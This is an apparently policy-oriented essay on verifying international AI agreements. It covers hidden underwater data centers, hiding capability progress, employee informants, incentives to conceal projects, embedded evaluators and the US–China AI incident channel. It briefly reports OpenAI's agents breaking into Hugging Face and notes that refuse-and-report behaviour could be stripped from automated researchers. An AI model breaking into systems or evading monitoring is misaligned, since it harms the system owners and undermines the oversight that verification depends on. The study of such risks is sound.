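Cold seawater can replace the cooling equipment that gives away data centers on land, so a state might consider hiding one on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a leading AI model there with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Underwater data centers exist, but on a much smaller scale. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney, Scotland. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. A Chinese company, Highlander, now operates commercial modules off Hainan. Microsoft's cylinder drew 240 kilowatts, while the cluster in the study would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times as much. Teague and colleagues estimate that the cluster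 would fill 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

They found that existing technology could supply the power and cooling. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians can fix many of these faults remotely, but someone has to reseat or clean a bad optical connection by hand. An operator using sealed capsules would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep bringing capsules to the surface.

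Once running, the site would be hard to find. Satellites would probably not detect its heat unless the water was shallow and calm. A floating sensor might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 km away, but that range is mostly within the 22 km of coastal water that a state controls, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar sound.

Construction would be much easier to detect. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes the same skills as building large pressure-resistant capsules. Rivals can watch the ships and shipyards by satellite. Ships would also return to the site regularly for maintenance.

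Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater training is technically possible but "a comparatively unlikely evasion route". Only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost would choose it. They think underground sites or disguised industrial buildings would be easier to build and repair, though perhaps easier to detect in operation. *Superintelligence Strategy* expressed more confidence that states would find underground data centers impractical. Teague and colleagues' ranking is a judgment, since they studied land sites in less detail, but it suggests that the seabed is not the main gap in detection.

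An underwater site might also be easier to attack anonymously. After the 2022 explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines, investigators confirmed sabotage but struggled to establish who was responsible.

### Why capability is harder to see than compute

As Arnold argued, a rival that has counted every chip may still misjudge a project, because better algorithms can matter as much as more compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years. The project would then be near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, but its AI would be just as capable.

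This matters less if the fear is that one state will get ahead of everyone else. A rival with more chips can use the same algorithms, if it knows them, to build something better, so a small hidden project would stay behind. But the hidden project could catch up if it found a better algorithm and kept it secret. It could also be dangerous without being ahead, for example if its AI could help make biological weapons.

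An idea for a better algorithm leaves no physical trace and may start with a few researchers and a modest experiment. In uranium enrichment, by contrast, each step toward a bomb requires more work from machines that inspectors can count.

Outsiders learn most about a model when its developer releases it, because they can then test it themselves. A project that kept its best model for its own researchers would avoid those tests. Baker and colleagues note that the model's economic, scientific or military effects might eventually reveal it, but perhaps only after it had caused harm or given its owner an advantage. Even then, observers might not be able to tell whether an advance came from a secret AI, a permitted one or ordinary research.

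MAIM's supporters most want to detect AI research done by AI, and most of what the public knows about it comes from AI developers. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

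Outsiders cannot check these figures, which depend on records that only the companies hold and on definitions that the companies chose. Anthropic also used its own models to rate Claude's share of the work. The measures may exaggerate progress too, since a company can produce much more code without making discoveries much faster. Even so, a rival would want to know about a rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months, and satellites could not have detected it if Anthropic had not announced it.

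Sensors inside a data center could reveal somewhat more, but the project's owner would have to let someone install them. Baker and colleagues think measurements such as power draw may show whether chips are training a model or running one, but not exactly what kind of model or for what purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect even that distinction to be difficult to make if the operator is trying to deceive the inspectors.

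### Employees as sources

People who work on a project can reveal facts that outsiders can't learn by watching its buildings. An engineer may know whether a model can do research by itself, how quickly it is improving and whether managers plan to release it. But like the Iraqi engineer who described the calutrons, each employee may know only part of the project. A technician who replaces chips may know a site's size but nothing about the model, and a researcher may know the model well but not where all its copies are.

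Many people contribute to a leading model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out builders, maintenance workers and suppliers' staff, who could also expose a hidden site.

If each contributor independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 3% for a team of 30, 25% for a team the size of GPT-4's, and 71% for one the size of Gemini's. A government could choose a few loyal people and watch them closely, but small teams have usually made slow progress. AI that does research lets a small team move faster. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of potential informants, though people would probably still lead the organization and maintain the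 buildings. Automating research could therefore make a project more threatening while leaving fewer people able to reveal it.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require automated researchers to refuse prohibited work and report it. They acknowledge that a state could remove this behavior or never add it. But someone would have to do that, and that person could become an informant.

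Formal whistleblower programs would make it easier for employees to report violations. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, employees could privately see some of what their employer had told the inspectors and would regularly meet an inspector in person. They could report anonymously, perhaps for a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions in their answers. These methods need no new technology, so states could introduce them quickly. However, their reliability is uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

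Such programs also work best when the state being watched cooperates. MAIM is meant to operate before any agreement to cooperate exists, and without one, an employee who gave a project's secrets to a foreign government would usually be committing espionage. A rival would have to recruit spies, steal files or wait for leaks to the press. It would also have to decide whether to believe what it learned, and a claim that a secret model can improve itself would be hard to confirm without access to the model.

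## Whether sabotage threats would push AI projects into hiding

Foreigners now follow a country's AI companies through leaks, published results and outside tests. A government that feared sabotage could try to close off these sources. There is no public example of a state hiding an AI project for this reason. The argument that states would do so rests on the nuclear record and on what states would gain from secrecy.

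### How a credible threat makes secrecy pay

Suppose a project is worth 100 points to a state if it succeeds, and takes 60 points to build openly or 75 in secret. Rivals are certain to find an open project but have a 40% chance of finding a secret one. If they attack, they stop the project 80% of the time. The state's best choice depends on how likely rivals are to attack a project they find.

| Chance that rivals attack a project they find | Expected gain if open | Expected gain if secret | Best choice |
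|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 22 | Build openly |
| 50% | 0 | 9 | Build in secret |
| 90% | −32 | −4 | Don't build |

The state should build in secret once the chance of attack passes about 31%, and give up at about 78%. Between those levels, the threat drives the project into hiding without stopping it. But if rivals could find 80% of secret projects, the state would do best to build openly or not at all. Rivals can find a large cluster of chips far more easily than they can judge what an AI can do, so a threat seems more likely to make states hide their progress than their data centers.

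A threat of sabotage also gives a state a reason to hurry. If the red line is fully automated AI research, a state that means to cross it wants to finish soon afterward, and safety tests and pauses give rivals more time to sabotage the project. That risk would add to the competitive pressure against slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in 2026 that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

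Failed sabotage could make AI projects more secretive. Iraq organized a larger program in secret after the Osirak raid, and Iran kept inspectors out of its bombed plants. A company whose training run had been corrupted would restore a saved copy and look for whoever let the attacker in. Outside researchers, foreign employees and suppliers would be obvious suspects, and the company might shut them out. Rivals would then lose sources they needed to judge whether to escalate.

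Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to make projects more open. They argue that states won't rush to accept verification without a strong reason, and that MAIM would keep rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other". That could happen if a state that opened its project could count on not being sabotaged. But MIRI warns that coerced transparency needs the closest scrutiny before anyone trusts it, since a state under threat has reason to show only its harmless work.

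### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Leading AI projects differ from the nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran in ways that affect both how much they need to hide and how likely they are to succeed at it.

| | Secret nuclear programs | Leading AI projects | Effect on hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Government agencies | Companies with customers and investors | Harder |
| What rivals know at the start | Often little | That the project exists | Mainly progress is left to hide |
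| Key equipment | Made at home or bought in small lots | Chips from a few suppliers | Harder for newcomers |
| Protection from open attack | No nuclear weapons | American or Chinese nuclear weapons | Less necessary |
| What survives an attack | Fissile material, if moved in time | Copies of the model | Less need to hide buildings |
| Dangerous interval | Years | Perhaps months | Easier |

A company that vanished from the market would lose the customers and investors who help pay for its chips. MIRI adds that a government may let its companies press ahead because it fears that intervening would make it lose the race. The same fear could make it reluctant to take over a company and hide the work.

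A company can operate openly and still hide its best model, selling one model while its researchers use a better one that outsiders have never seen. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehavior, warns in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise during such internal use, often long before release. Companies already keep unreleased models to themselves for commercial reasons, so a threat of sabotage would only have to make them do so for longer.

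Few companies supply chips, so it is hard for a state without chips to start a secret project. This constrains the United States much less, because its companies already own most of the world's AI compute.

Nuclear weapons protect American and Chinese data centers from open attack better than rock protected Fordow. Hackers and disloyal employees are more likely dangers, so a threatened government would have more reason to vet staff and isolate networks than to build underground. Those measures would also hide progress from foreign intelligence, but they could raise the risk of war if they worked too well. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

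The main product of an AI project is its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. If an attacker destroys the data center, a saved copy preserves most of the work, just as Iran's 60% enriched uranium preserves most of the enrichment work if an attacker destroys the plant. But weights can also be copied without limit, and a thief can copy them while leaving the original in place. Each extra copy makes the project harder to destroy but easier to steal from, and no copy is useful without chips to run it.

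Hiding is easier when the dangerous interval is short. If rivals had a 5% chance of discovering a secret each month, it would have a 74% chance of lasting six months but only a 16% chance of lasting three years. But a large data center usually takes longer than six months to build. A state that decided late to hide its project would therefore have to use chips it had already installed, perhaps in a building its rivals knew well, though it could still hide what the chips were doing.

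### Data centers hit in the 2026 war

The war with Iran showed how exposed data centers are. In early March 2026, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Amazon had divided its Emirati operation into three groups of data centers so that it could survive the loss of one, but the attack disrupted two. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

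These attacks show that drones can put a surface data center out of service, and that backups meant for accidents may not be enough in a war. But they are weak evidence for MAIM, because the data centers served ordinary cloud customers and were in countries without nuclear weapons, and the war had already begun. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. It is too early to tell whether the strikes will lead companies to bury or disguise new data centers.

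### Would announcing a breakthrough deter sabotage?

There is no equivalent of a nuclear test to prove that an AI can improve itself. A rival could doubt an announcement alone as easily as India could doubt A. Q. Khan's boast, because companies attract customers and investors by appearing to be ahead.

Evidence that others could check would be more persuasive. For example, the developer could publish a proof of a famous unsolved conjecture in a form that a computer can verify. Suppose a rival thought there was a 10% chance that the developer had made a breakthrough, and the developer had a 90% chance of producing such a proof with the breakthrough but only a 3% chance without it. The proof would raise the rival's estimate to 77%.

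A proof doesn't reveal where the model runs, but it shows only mathematical skill, so the rival would still have to guess whether the AI could design weapons or its own successor. A successful cyberattack would be more alarming, but it would also show the victim which flaw to fix.

If rivals believe the announcement, whether they hold back depends on when it comes. A state might deter an attack by revealing new weapons or strong defenses that its AI had already given it. But if it had only just automated its research, it would be telling rivals that it had crossed the red line and that they still had time to act. A state can wait to announce a nuclear program until it has a working bomb, but AI projects have no agreed finishing point, so a state might feel safe enough to announce success while rivals thought they could still stop it.

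AI companies have nonetheless announced steps toward automated research, and no rival government is publicly known to have responded with sabotage. MIRI asked in 2025 why states did not already threaten or sabotage AI projects, apart from restricting exports, and left the question open. Governments may think current systems are too far from superintelligence, may doubt the companies' figures, or may already be carrying out sabotage that nobody has made public. The lack of known sabotage so far is therefore weak evidence of how a rival would react to news that a company no longer needed people to do its research.

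### Showing rivals enough without giving them a target list

States could agree to declare their large data centers. The locations of many are already public, so declaring them would reveal little to an attacker. Any large undeclared data center would then break the agreement, whatever it was running. But as in Iraq, a state could describe its declared sites accurately and still leave others out, especially small ones.

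Inspecting what the chips are doing is harder, because inspections could expose a developer's methods and weights to theft. Hendrycks and Khoja favor location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. In principle, software could search a developer's records on site and report to inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. Rivals would then learn whether the developer was complying without learning how its models worked. But rivals would have to trust that the developer could not fool the software, and the developer would have to trust that rivals had not designed it to spy.

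These checks suit AI in one respect, because a known data center's most valuable secrets are in its computers rather than its location. A government might therefore accept visits to the building if it could keep the model weights out of reach. But it could refuse if it feared hackers more than bombs, because every inspection system gives hackers another way in.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

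Companies have begun to try one remedy, outside evaluators. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, leading American AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that committed them to independent external auditors or evaluators.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and holding early talks with several other organizations.

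OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

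This access is valuable because tests of finished models come too late. Apollo Research points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

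It is also unclear how independent the evaluators are. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Tom's Guide notes that the companies still largely control what outsiders may see and publish. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), apparently a repost of a CNBC report. Either way, staff who fear dismissal may tell evaluators less.

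Anthropic lets evaluators see sensitive information, such as details of its compute and training, and has them publish evidence and conclusions about risk. This could help reassure foreign governments, because a rival could learn from a report that a model lacked some dangerous ability without learning how to copy or attack the model. But Beijing may not believe METR, an American organization working by agreement with American companies. The evaluators also assess how dangerous the models are, not whether Washington intends to use them to dominate China.

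A credible threat of sabotage could end this access. An evaluator who can see what an employee sees would know much of what a saboteur needs, so a government that fears sabotage could restrict or remove evaluators. Iran similarly accused IAEA inspectors of helping its enemies. Evaluators are therefore easiest to admit while nobody expects an attack.

### The US–China dialogue and the incident channel

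Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had already led a first session that month, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

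The two governments still had to decide what the channel was for. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed questions for the November talks: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents. On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

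Trump and Xi made little visible progress on these details when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump said afterward that both wanted at least minimal safeguards but, when asked what those would be, said they had not gone into definitions. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

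United Daily News had reported that the next session of the dialogue was confirmed for November 27. But in December the Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It also reported that senior Chinese AI figures had rejected the American executives' calls to slow down. One of them, Gong Ke, still wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and put the channel into use.

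A working channel between governments could prevent some mistaken attacks. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese systems, it was unclear how either government would show it had not ordered an attack. A prompt call with technical records might help, especially if the other side had already noticed the intrusion.

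The channel would help less with a hidden project. Reporting an accident would reveal that the project existed, and perhaps how far it had advanced, so its owner would have reason to stay silent. VOA reports that Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Covert sabotage would undermine the channel further. If Washington and Beijing were secretly corrupting each other's training runs, each would have reason to deny it, and neither could easily believe the other's assurance that a real accident was not sabotage.
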